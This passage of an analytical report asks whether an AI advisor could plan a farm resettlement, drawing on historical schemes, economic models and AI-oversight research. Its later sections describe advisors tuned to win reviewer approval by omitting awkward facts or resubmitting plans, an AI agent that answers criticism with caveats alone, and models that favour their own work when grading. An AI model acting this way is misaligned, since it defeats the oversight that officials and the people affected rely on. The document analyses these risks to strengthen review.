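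The government lifted the ban on 24 November 2021, seven months after announcing it, under pressure from plantation owners and protesting farmers. The quick reversal didn't bring back the harvest, partly because importers couldn't get the foreign currency to buy fertiliser. The situation improved only slowly in 2023, after an international loan. The president had chosen a goal the country couldn't reach in one season and ignored the people who told him so. Missing knowledge was not the main problem, since farmers, economists and the government's own records all pointed to the same result.

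### The Green Revolution

The Green Revolution spread new varieties of wheat and rice across much of Asia and Latin America from the 1960s. It was as scientific and standardised as any scheme Scott criticises. Breeders at a few research centres developed seeds for millions of farmers they would never meet. The new plants had short, stiff stems, so they didn't fall over when extra fertiliser made their heads of grain heavier.

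The breeders tested the seeds for years before India imported them in bulk. In Mexico, Norman Borlaug's team grew two generations of wheat a year at two sites with very different altitudes and climates, and kept the plants that did well at both. This saved time and produced wheat that could grow in many other places. Indian scientists tried the Mexican wheats at research stations and on farmers' fields before the government imported 18,000 tons of seed in 1966. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

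Breeders also kept correcting their mistakes. Indian buyers disliked the red Mexican grain, so scientists produced amber varieties. The first famous high-yield rice, IR8, tasted bad and was vulnerable to pests, and later varieties tasted better and resisted pests better. Progress was slower in much of Africa, where the early seeds often didn't suit local conditions and breeders had to start again with other crops. The economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in 2003 that, without the new varieties, people in developing countries would have eaten 13 to 14 percent fewer calories in 2000.

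Most farmers could refuse the new seed. A farmer could sow the new wheat in one corner of a field and compare it with the old at harvest, losing only that corner if it failed. Farmers had less choice where governments tied cheap credit or fertiliser to the new seed, and in Indonesia officials sometimes pressed them hard to plant it. Sri Lanka introduced its fertiliser subsidy in 1962 to persuade farmers to switch to high-yield rice, according to the Sunday Observer's *The fertiliser ban that went awry*. But subsidies still leave farmers more choice than confiscating their grain does.

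The successful scheme also had harmful effects. Farmers in the Indian Punjab pumped out groundwater faster than rain replaced it. Richer farmers with irrigation often gained first, while those who couldn't use the new seeds had to sell their crops at lower prices. In Sri Lanka, farmers used too much fertiliser because it was cheap, and nitrate levels in the groundwater of some coastal farming areas exceed international safety limits.

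The new seeds also made it harder to return to farming without chemical fertilizer. According to IWMI, the water research institute where Drechsel works, scientists had bred Sri Lanka's high-yield rice to receive large amounts of chemical nutrients. By 2021 traditional varieties covered less than 1 percent of the country's rice land. The earlier scheme's success was part of the reason the ban did so much damage.

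### Comparing the five schemes

| Scheme | Tested first? | Could farmers refuse? | Honest reporting? | Speed | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet collectivization | Few joined voluntarily, and the state then used force | No | News of hunger reached Moscow, which blamed sabotage | From under 5 to over 60 percent of households in about three years | High, because family farms had gone and the state relied on the grain |
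| Groundnut scheme | No | Few farmed the first site | Public criticism, which ministers resisted | 150,000 acres planned for the first year | About £36 million written off |
| Great Leap Forward | No | No | Officials inflated harvests and leaders punished critics | Nationwide within months | Large grain reserves, and political embarrassment |
| Sri Lanka's ban | No | No | Open warnings, which the president ignored | Two weeks from announcement to law | Easy to repeal, but fertiliser was slow to return |
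| Green Revolution | Yes, for years | Usually | Farmers saw their own results | Decades, though faster in some regions | Low at first, then higher as old seeds disappeared |

Honest reporting did not prevent mistakes. Critics in Britain and Sri Lanka could speak in public, but both governments went ahead with their schemes. Neither scheme caused a mass famine, though, which is what Scott would expect in countries where governments can lose elections.

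The resettlement plan looks more like the failures than like the Green Revolution. The ministry hasn't tested it, it covers the whole country in three years, and families have no clear way to refuse. But these past schemes aren't enough evidence to conclude that it will probably fail.

Unlike the failures, the Green Revolution was tested, gradual and mostly voluntary, but five cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. It also wasn't really a sweeping plan, because each farmer could adopt the seed without waiting for anyone else and could try a little first, which a family moving to a new village can't do.

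The larger problem is selection bias, which Laitin also found in Scott's book. Alexander asks whether the book's failures are interesting because they are unusual. Historians write about disasters, but hardly anyone writes about a government that prevented a lot of illness by adding iodine to salt. Suppose 20 of 100 large schemes ended in disaster, and all 20 had skipped a trial. If 60 of the other 80 had also skipped one, then 20 of the 80 untested schemes failed, or 25 percent. If only 10 of them had, then 20 of the 30 untested schemes failed, or 67 percent. The list of disasters is the same in both cases, so the ministry can't use it to work out which figure is closer to the truth.

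Comparisons within each case are more useful. Markevich and colleagues compared provinces under one government, as did Meng and colleagues, so they could examine why some places suffered more than others without needing a fair sample of all the schemes in history. Their results support narrower conclusions than "large plans fail". A quota that stays fixed when the harvest falls can starve people even where there is enough food overall, and the same would be true of a quota calculated by an AI advisor.

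## Whether an AI advisor can acquire local knowledge

If Chinese planners in 1959 had known how much grain each district grew, they could have set quotas that left everyone enough to eat. Some economists expect AI to give planners this kind of knowledge and much more. If they are right, the farm ministry's advisor could one day know about the salty well and the unregistered goats, and the ministry would have less reason to distrust a plan drawn up far from the farms.

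### The economic case for central control

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the most careful version of this case in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They accept Hayek's argument that whoever has the relevant knowledge should make the decisions, but point out that it assumes this knowledge is hard to move. If AI can bring the knowledge to the centre, decisions can be made there too.

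The model has two local managers and a headquarters. Suppose each manager runs a café. No contract can specify how hard a manager should work at learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, so managers work harder at this if they expect to keep more of the resulting earnings. The three parties bargain over those earnings, and each gets a better deal if it could do well without the others. A manager who owns the café could run it alone, so owning it gives the manager a better deal and more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes.

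The result depends on two numbers. The *coordination multiplier*, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together rather than just one. The *autonomy parameter*, α, is the share of the effort's value that the manager could still produce without headquarters. Let v be what a little extra effort adds when headquarters and one manager run that manager's café. The model divides earnings by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. For that extra effort the manager receives

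- λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
- v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns one

plus a share of what all three earn together, which is the same in both cases. The first amount is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. If a manager alone could produce a fifth of the value (α = 0.2), λ must exceed 1.6, so coordination has to make effort over 60 percent more valuable. Central ownership is then certainly better. It can also be better at a lower λ, because headquarters works harder too when it owns the cafés.

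Now suppose, as Hayek did, that a manager's knowledge can't be transferred, and that a café is worthless without it. Headquarters and one manager then gain nothing from headquarters owning the other café, since the person who knows how to run it is missing. The multiplier drops out of their bargain, and local ownership is better however large λ is. With v = 100 and α = 0.2, a manager's reward for the extra effort would be:

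| | Headquarters owns both cafés | Each manager owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge can move, λ = 1.5 | 25 | 26.7 |
| Knowledge can move, λ = 1.8 | 30 | 26.7 |
| Knowledge cannot move, any λ | 16.7 | 26.7 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is taking firms out of the bottom row. AI systems can read archives nobody had time to search, learn experts' skills from recordings of their work, and find patterns people had missed. A shopkeeper used to know better than a distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now work this out from its sales data.

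Headquarters must also be able to process everything it receives. If there are N managers and headquarters can handle only K of their businesses at once, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For 800 villages with α = 0.2, λ must exceed 9.6 to favour central control if the centre can handle 100 villages, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all 800. AI raises K, the number of villages the centre can handle, so it strengthens the case for central control even where the knowledge was never tacit.

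The evidence so far comes mainly from shops. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The share of sales held by the four largest American retailers rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. This fits the theory, but chains may also have grown because they could buy more cheaply, and a larger market share doesn't show that their central decisions were better. When Anthropic let an AI model run a small online shop, the shop failed to make a profit, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect later versions of the model to do much better.

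### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that λ is at least 1, so central direction can never make local effort less valuable. But a national planting calendar could make a skilled farmer's effort less valuable on unusual soil. The ministry can use the formula to calculate how large the gains from coordination must be, but not to determine whether its plan would produce any.

Knowledge in the model is also something a manager already has and can hand over intact. The manager can't falsify it, as a farmer can by hiding goats, and nobody has to learn anything by trial and error. The parties also choose together who will own what and then bargain over the proceeds. Families whom the state orders to move don't get to bargain like this, so a plan could raise total output and still leave them poorer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that economic centralisation can concentrate political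 power.

In the model, headquarters both processes the information and makes the decision, but in the farm ministry the advisor would process the information and officials would decide. A better advisor would therefore raise K without helping officials check its work, and might make checking harder by basing the plan on more information than they could read.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI systems can fail in rare situations for which they have little data, and that people on the spot may still read faces better. They expect such cases to become fewer as AI improves. But a country with 800 new villages will have many local oddities, even if each is rare.

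### Which objections survive better AI

The AI company Thinking Machines agrees with Hayek that central planning failed because of the nature of productive knowledge, which it calls "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately". It says anyone trying to gather this knowledge for a central AI system will have the same trouble. DBx, who blogs at Café Hayek, quotes the company's remarks from a Wall Street Journal report of 16 July 2026 and comments that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. That conclusion is hasty, because the four adjectives describe different obstacles, and AI can already remove some of them.

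"Local" and "fleeting" describe facts that people have recorded in scattered places or could easily record, though the facts may soon change. Acemoglu's argument in his Project Syndicate essay rests partly on such facts. He cites Hayek's remark that this kind of knowledge can't enter into statistics, and concludes that even an all-powerful language model couldn't cope with it. But the objection applies to statistical totals, and computers no longer need to reduce local facts to totals.

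An advisor can have the facts without noticing what they imply. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* retells the economist Israel Kirzner's story of a mother who pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes her baby, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear container. She could have made it in her kitchen for less than a dollar. Similarly, the farm ministry's advisor could have a drilling log that mentions salt and never connect it with the site of village 412. But an AI system can put much more effort into looking for such connections than a busy official can, so a lasting human advantage is unlikely here too.

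Tacit knowledge is harder for an AI to acquire. Cosmos Institute describes a bank manager who senses during a meeting that a borrower is in trouble but couldn't list the cues. A model might learn to detect the same cues from video, just as self-driving cars learned to drive, a skill Polanyi thought no amount of theory could replace. Cosmos Institute replies that driving is mostly physical, whereas the bank manager is interpreting what people mean and has her own reputation at stake. This may be true, but people once said similar things about driving. An overseer shouldn't approve or reject a plan based on a guess about what AI will be unable to learn.

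Cosmos Institute makes a better argument, that a system that learns from records is limited by what somebody chose to record. More computing power won't reveal the beans missing from the farm ministry's register. Cameras and soil sensors would help, though someone still has to choose where to put them. A planner also sometimes doesn't need to have the farmers' skill, as the Indonesian study showed when it used soil maps to find places where that skill would still work.

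Knowledge "held privately" includes facts that people have a reason to hide. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, but argues that planners would still struggle to get truthful answers and that people would game whatever the planners measured. Better AI could catch some of the lies, for example by comparing the goats a family reports with the state of its pasture, but families would then have a reason to hide their goats better. The objection survives because more intelligence at the centre doesn't change what people stand to gain. A ministry could get more honest answers by promising not to use them against anyone, if families believed the promise.

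The most durable objection concerns facts that don't exist yet, which none of the company's adjectives covers. In *Markets and Machines*, Boettke and Giguère argue that prices don't exist until people buy and sell, so an algorithm can't collect them beforehand. If buyers didn't compete for lithium, nobody would know its price. An advisor can read prices wherever families trade freely. But if the ministry supplied all the seed and bought all the maize at a fixed price, the plan would destroy information that the advisor needs.

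Cosmos Institute makes a similar point with the Walkman, which, like television, people wanted partly because it existed. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. An AI system could have the same sort of hunch as Morita, but somebody would still have to put the product on sale to find out whether people wanted it. Likewise, however capable the advisor becomes, somebody will have to build a new well to find out how families will share it.

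### How good advice could use up what people know

If the advisor does learn a great deal from farmers, and they then rely on its advice, they may stop learning the things that made the advice good. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this problem mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*.

People in the model need two kinds of knowledge to decide well. General knowledge, such as how maize responds to late rain, is shared by a community. Specific knowledge, such as how wet a particular field is today, concerns one person's situation. Knowing how wet the field is doesn't help a farmer who doesn't know what maize needs. A farmer who studies his own field learns about both, and adds a little to what the whole community knows. But he does it for the sake of his own field and ignores the benefit to everyone else.

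When an accurate AI advisor gives a farmer the specific answer he needs, he studies less. This is reasonable for him, since he gets a good decision for less work. But the community learns less from him, and its old knowledge goes out of date as pests and weather change.

Let X be the community's stock of general knowledge, L what people add to it in a year, and d how much the world changes. The next year's stock, X′, follows from

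1/X′ = 1/(X + L) + d

If X = 5, L = 5 and d = 0.1, the stock of general knowledge stays at 5, because learning exactly replaces what goes out of date. If AI advice halves L to 2.5, the stock falls to 4.3 after a year and would eventually settle at about 3.9 if L stayed there. But L falls again, because specific knowledge is worth less to people with less general knowledge, so they have even less reason to study.

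Whether this decline can reinforce itself until no knowledge is left depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. When the stock is already small and halves again, the community needs only about a quarter as much effort to maintain it. The stock recovers if people cut their effort by half, but keeps shrinking if they cut it to an eighth. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10 percent fall in the reward reduces effort by about a third. Above 4, a community that starts with too little knowledge loses all of it, and once AI advice is accurate enough, every community does. Below 4, communities don't lose all their knowledge this way, but more accurate advice still shrinks the stock.

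The communities in the model share knowledge only among themselves, so each could represent a single valley. In that case, they would lose the local knowledge that could correct the advisor. If farmers planted by the advisor's calendar for twenty years and the rains shifted, fewer of them might notice that the calendar was wrong. The ministry would also hear fewer objections, and could easily take that as a sign that the calendar was working.

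This is only a possibility. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that Acemoglu and colleagues never estimate the elasticity on which the result depends. The best evidence Kallel and El Louadi find comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. But the same reasoning may have moved to private conversations, and people may use the time they save to learn something else. Kallel and El Louadi think the mechanism would fail if people regularly spent that time on work that adds to public knowledge.

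In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that generations in the model never overlap, so it has no older people to teach the young. Grandparents would probably slow the loss of knowledge on a settled farm. They would help less after a resettlement, because much of what they know is about a valley the family has left.

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI systems that produce new general knowledge themselves. The stock of general knowledge then never falls to zero, though better personal advice still reduces it. They expect such systems to work best where a computer can check the answers, as in games and formal proofs. A field trial of maize takes a season, so an advisor would learn about farming much more slowly than about mathematics.

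One of their remedies is to make AI advice deliberately less accurate. Where general knowledge has fallen too low, a government would suspend the advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge, then permanently cap the advice's accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible, and a ministry would struggle to justify giving hungry farmers worse advice than it could. Better sharing of what people learn doesn't have this drawback, because in the model it always makes people better off. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) adds that knowledge holds up better in professions with compulsory training, where people can't cut their learning so sharply. The ministry could pay some farmers in each district to keep choosing their own planting dates and publish the results, which would also show whether the advisor's calendar still worked.

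The ministry might also want more than one advisor. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed a summary back to them. Systems trained on nearby or specialised data improved learning in every setting modelled. Replacing them with a single global system made people worse informed about at least one thing. So a national advisor could be excellent on average and still mislead one district about its soil.

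### Who gained from AI advice in Kenya

Models can't show how people use AI advice. The best evidence on that comes from *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, which reports a 2023 experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. The researchers gave 322 of them, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4 that answered questions over WhatsApp. One coffee seller asked how to refuse customers who wanted credit. Someone planning to grow maize asked how to earn more without spending more, when pests were ruining other farmers' crops.

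Otis and colleagues found that the AI assistant had no clear effect on average revenue and profit. But it made owners who had been doing worse than the median before the experiment do nearly 10 percent worse, and it may have helped those above the median do over 15 percent better. The loss is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain is less certain, since results like it would turn up about 7 times in 100 even if the assistant had no effect.

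Both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that everyone received both generic suggestions, such as cutting prices, and more tailored ones. The groups differed in which suggestions they followed. The article illustrates this with a price cut that loses money and new gaming accessories for rent that bring in more.

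This suggests that the stronger owners were better at judging what would suit their own business, but the experiment doesn't separate judgement from ability to pay. Announcing a lower price costs nothing, whereas new accessories cost money that a struggling owner may not have. The weaker owners might have recognised the better advice but been unable to afford to follow it. A further experiment could give some of them cash and others an experienced person to help them choose.

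The owners were also unusual, as their average age was about 26 and 90 percent had at least started college. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer models may give fewer bad suggestions. But the assistant knew only what owners typed into WhatsApp, and a better model would still have to find out whether a shop's customers cared about price.

The owners could ignore advice they didn't like, but families under the resettlement plan could not. Suppose an advisor makes ten suggestions for a village. Seven would each raise its income by 10, and three would each lower it by 20. If the villagers can spot and reject the bad ones, they gain 70. If the ministry imposes all ten, they gain only 10. Making the advice compulsory could therefore lose most of the benefit of the good suggestions.

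### AI advice to farmers

Farmers have used digital advice for years, mostly through text messages, recorded calls and videos. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, an opinion piece, cites more than 15 randomised trials in eight countries and a combined analysis that found such services raise yields overall. Some early services had little effect, including text messages in India and videos in Burkina Faso. These results show that advice from a distance can help, but most of these services didn't use the kind of AI that could plan a resettlement.

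Studies of newer AI systems mostly report what farmers think of them. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five pilot services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, and reports high satisfaction in a study of 800 farmers. In Ghana, *Pezego-HITL* (2026) surveyed 36 farmers, who strongly agreed that they trusted AI advice more when they knew an agricultural officer had checked it. Most also thought the system had saved much of their crop, but this was their own estimate. Farmers can be satisfied with advice that doesn't improve their harvest, and an officer's approval is useful only if the officer knows the field or takes the time to look at it.

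*Kissan-Dost* (2026) comes closer to showing how an AI system could acquire local knowledge. The researchers connected sensors in farmers' fields to a WhatsApp chatbot. It told one cotton grower that soil moisture had fallen to 30 percent, that no rain was due for five days, and that he should water by the next evening. Farmers used the chatbot nearly every day, although they had largely stopped looking at the project's dashboard by its second week. Each phase lasted only 15 days, so this is evidence about use, not harvests. Still, the system obtained a fact about one field on one day, which Hayek thought no central office could have in time. It had to measure the soil to get that number and could not have worked it out from the ministry's register.

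Larger trials should show whether such advice improves harvests. Abate et al. (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered a plan to test an AI service called Farmer.Chat in 600 Kenyan villages over two seasons, measuring farmers' knowledge, yields and household income. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* covers 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria, and *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) is due to run until January 2028. Reporting results separately for farmers who were already doing well and those who were struggling would also show whether the Kenyan pattern holds on farms. The farmers in these trials stay on land they know, so even a large gain in yields would not show how well an advisor could guide families who had just moved.

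## Whether a plan is easier to check than to make

Even if the farm ministry's advisor learned everything that farmers know, it would still have to submit its plan to officials who hadn't. Officials usually assume that they can manage this, because judging a piece of work takes less skill than producing it. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without being able to cook. But some researchers who study AI oversight think that the assumption fails for sweeping plans by very capable systems. Their argument runs as follows:

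1. A plan is good or bad because of its consequences.
2. Judging those consequences beforehand takes a model of the world about as good as the advisor's.
3. The overseer has no such model.
4. So the overseer's approval is only weak evidence that the plan is good.

The argument comes from debates about plans more dangerous than resettling farmers, such as designs for technology that no human engineer understands. It applies to the ministry too, partly because a real plan leaves many decisions for later. Suppose one line of the plan is "survey the soil in each village, then choose its crops". An official who approves that line is trusting the advisor's judgement on 800 choices that nobody can check, because the advisor hasn't made them yet.

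### The dispute over verification

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, takes nearly the opposite view. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, alignment researcher John Wentworth writes that Christiano thinks people can generally verify a solution fairly easily, which would make it safe to delegate a great deal of work. Everyday experience gives this view some support. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and auditors often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort it took to commit.

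Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, but solving it may take an hour. Problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly belong to a class called NP, and most computer scientists believe that some of them have no quick method of solution. Wentworth points out in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this is a claim about problems selected because their solutions are easy to check. As a counterexample, Wentworth gives the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write a program that prints one word and ends, but no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop.

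One commenter compared this to a pile of sand. Anyone asked for a pile more than six inches tall can make one of twelve inches, but checking a pile barely over six inches would take very precise instruments. The commenter suggested sending the borderline pile back and asking for a taller one. The ministry could do the same with any plan that doesn't obviously provide enough water.

Another participant answered that this won't work against an adversary, who will look for a case that seems clear but isn't. It can also fail without an adversary. If no record shows that the river beside the new villages sometimes runs dry, nothing in the plan will look borderline.

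Wentworth thinks such hidden faults are normal, and that thorough research on a random object in Wentworth's house, such as the refrigerator or the flip-flops, would usually turn up defects that make life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. A commenter disagreed, having found mostly clever features when looking closely at popular products, and added that people benefit enormously from relying on work they couldn't do themselves. Both can be right, since a refrigerator with a hidden defect can still keep food cold. A sweeping plan tolerates hidden defects less well because its parts depend on one another.

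### Finding a flaw and certifying that there is none

To reject a plan, an overseer needs to find only one fatal flaw, which may take far less knowledge than the planner had. An overseer could have rejected Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban using simple arithmetic about nitrogen, without predicting anything else about the economy. Overseers can therefore reject many bad plans without being able to model their effects as well as the advisor can.

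A good plan is harder to check than a bad one because, to certify it, the overseer has to rule out every fatal flaw, including kinds that nobody has thought of. Software has the same problem, since an attacker can hide a weakness in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. Even in mathematics, where the rules are strict, it took eleven years for anyone to find the mistake in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map.

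A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post gave a good reply for Christiano's side. People may struggle to find a weakness in a program, but they can usually confirm one that somebody points out, and AI systems could do this for them. The participant had looked at results from a contest for harmful code that appears innocent, and found that lay people could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

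One objection was that an overseer who fixes each flaw an AI system reports still has no reason to believe the system when it says there are no more. The other was that people wouldn't notice flaws that nobody can confirm, so the lack of known examples proves little. The participant suggested looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, anyone who doubts that a weakness is real can check by watching someone exploit it.

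The ministry has no equivalent of that attack for much of its plan. If a critic points to a drilling log that mentions salt, an official can read the log, but officials can only form an opinion about a prediction that families will quarrel over the well.

Overseers also need to decide how many missed flaws are acceptable. Wentworth's side argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if a missed error meant death. The other side replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that condition either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a problem. This is reasonable for work that people can correct later. But a resettlement can still fail if officials catch only half of its fatal flaws.

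### Making the advisor show its work

Another commenter noted that a product of two primes is easy to make and hard to recognise. Someone asked whether 8,051 is such a number would have to try one divisor after another, but if its maker also supplies the factors 83 and 97, a single multiplication is enough. The check was hard because the maker had withheld the factors. Similarly, a programmer who says that a program will stop can explain why, and the overseer can return any explanation that is too hard to follow. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be an extreme case of this.

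The ministry could require the advisor to submit evidence for each village site, including a dated drilling log and the calculation of how many people the well can supply. It could also restrict what kinds of plan the advisor may submit. Many websites don't let users post raw web code, because it is hard to check that the code is harmless, and accept only a simpler format in which users can do little damage. The ministry might similarly require that no village depend on a single well and that no family move before its harvest is in. An official can check those rules without understanding crop models. The rules would exclude some good plans, and the ministry would have to decide whether the extra safety is worth it.

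This works less well when nobody can say precisely what a good result would be. Wentworth imagines an AI system handing over a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator best serves its buyer's long-term values. The buyer couldn't check the proof, because it would have to start from a statement of those values, and people don't understand their own values well enough to tell whether the statement is correct. A proof that the resettlement best serves the country would have the same problem.

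### What the villagers can check

The advisor understands crop science better than officials do, but officials can know as much as the advisor about the water in a particular valley if they ask the people who drink it. In Tanzania, the elders of Mahambe recognised that officials had chosen a bad site. The ministry could send each of its 800 site plans to people who live nearby, so no single person would need to understand the whole scheme.

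Some villagers would have reasons to mislead the ministry. A family that wants to stay may call a good site bad, and a landowner who expects to sell may praise a poor one. But local objections are often specific enough to check. If a villager says that the well turns salty in August, an official can taste the water that month.

Villagers can't see problems that arise only when all the villages carry out their plans. If 400,000 households sell the same maize in the same month, the price may collapse, even if each village's plan looked sensible to the people who reviewed it. The advisor's advantage is greatest for these effects, and local review does little to reduce it.

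### How much approval is worth

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the plans an advisor might submit is sound. Reviewers pass every sound plan and only 5 percent of the unsound ones, which seems strict. Out of 10,000 plans, all 100 sound ones pass, but so do 495 of the 9,900 unsound ones. The ministry therefore approves 595 plans, of which only about 17 percent are sound. In general, if b is the share of submitted plans that are sound and f is the share of unsound plans that pass, the share of approved plans that are sound is

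b / (b + f(1 − b))

| Share of submitted plans that are sound | 5% of unsound plans pass | 1% pass | 0.1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

Approval does raise the chance that a plan is sound, from 1 percent to 17 percent, but few ministers would move two million people on those odds. For 90 percent of approved plans to be sound, reviewers could pass no more than about 1 in every 890 unsound plans.

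Nobody knows what share of plans are sound, and a capable advisor with the right aims might do much better than 1 in 100. But sweeping plans are less likely to work because they tend to depend on more assumptions. If the resettlement depended on ninety independent assumptions instead of ten, each 95 percent likely, its chance of working would fall from about 60 percent to about 1 percent.

A second group of reviewers helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also passes 5 percent of unsound plans, independently of the first group, about 25 of the 9,900 unsound plans get through both, and 80 percent of approved plans are sound. If both groups miss the same flaws, the share of approved plans that are sound stays at 17 percent.

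Reviewers in science are far less consistent than this example assumes. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS ran an experiment in which two committees each time reviewed the same papers. As Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and repeating the process would have reversed about half of the acceptances. These figures show that approval by a single panel of experts can depend heavily on who is on it. They don't show that reviewers often pass terrible work, since many of these papers were probably borderline.

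### Plans written to win approval

The 17 percent figure assumes that the advisor submits each plan once and that nobody has adapted the plans to the reviewers. If the advisor can instead submit up to twenty versions of an unsound plan, each with an independent 5 percent chance of passing, about 64 percent of unsound plans eventually pass (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Fewer than 2 percent of approved plans are then sound, so the review achieves almost nothing.

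An advisor can produce misleading plans without intending to deceive anyone. If its developers reward it for plans that reviewers approve, training will favour sound plans, but also plans that leave out facts the reviewers would object to. Even if reviewers approved only 5 percent of the unsound plans that humans wrote, that rate is little evidence of how often they would approve unsound plans from a system trained to please them.

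Kirgis and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI-written research. Generating a paper takes little effort, so a developer can submit many, announce the ones that a conference accepts and never mention the rest. The ministry should therefore ask how many versions of the resettlement plan the advisor wrote and how it chose among them, and ask to see some of the rejected ones.

Plans can also look better on paper than they turn out to be. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, describes tests in which people judged a language model's research ideas to be more novel but less feasible than researchers' own. After experts carried out both sets of ideas, the advantage in novelty disappeared, and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher. The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may have better ideas. But the reviewers changed their minds only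 after the work was done, and the ministry has to decide on a plan before that point.

### Splitting a plan and looking for contradictions

Overseers can make review easier by splitting a plan into claims that different people can check. For example, the claim that "Village 412 will have enough water" depends on how many people will live there, how much water each needs and how much the well gives in the driest month. If 2,500 people need 20 litres each a day, the village needs 50,000 litres a day. If the well gives only 40,000 litres a day in the driest month, an official can reject the site with simple arithmetic.

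With ten claims for each of the 800 villages, the ministry would have 8,000 to check. If 1 percent are false and checkers catch nine in ten of those, eight false claims remain. That may be tolerable if each affects one village, because the ministry can dig another well. It would be disastrous if all 800 villages depended on one of them, such as a claim that the new seed tolerates late rain. Checkers should spend most of their time on these shared claims.

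Splitting a plan into parts doesn't reveal unstated claims, and it can hide how claims interact. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written about whether people could evaluate AI systems' safety research, doubts that splitting helps much when the gap in expertise is very large. He suggests that a huge team of ordinary online workers couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, however finely the task was divided.

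Overseers can also look for contradictions, which takes no expertise in the subject. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* tested this on chess positions and forecasts, where people may not know the right answer. It found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. It also found that GPT-4, an older language model, forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, although a record can only improve.

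The ministry could ask its advisor the same question in several ways, weeks apart. If the advisor gives a 30 percent chance that a river will fail within two years and a 25 percent chance that it will fail within five, at least one figure is wrong, and officials can see this without knowing anything about the river. But the answers can also be consistent and wrong, as they would be if the advisor mistakenly believed that the river never fails.

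### AI critics

An AI critic can search a whole plan for faults far faster than an official can. An experiment by Kirgis and colleagues shows how useful such criticism can be, and how easily it can have no effect. They gave an AI agent, built on the model Claude Opus 4.8, the central question of each of two unpublished research papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional computing credit. It did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors, grading its two papers as they would conference submissions, rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

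The researchers had told the agent to send its drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the researchers later found. But the agent mostly responded by adding caveats and kept pursuing the same unpromising ideas. A planning advisor warned about the salty well might likewise add that "water quality may vary by season" and leave the village where it was. The ministry should therefore read the criticism itself and ask what the advisor changed in response.

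The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI agent had written them. A repeat on one paper with a different model gave similar results. The experiment also bears on the dispute between Christiano and Wentworth. Checking was much quicker than making, since the authors could judge in days what had taken them months to work out. But they could judge so well because they had spent those months on the same question.

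AI critics are less reliable when they give an overall verdict, particularly on work like their own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models favoured their own judgements, and those of related models, even after the researchers allowed for real differences in quality. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce this bias and could make it worse.

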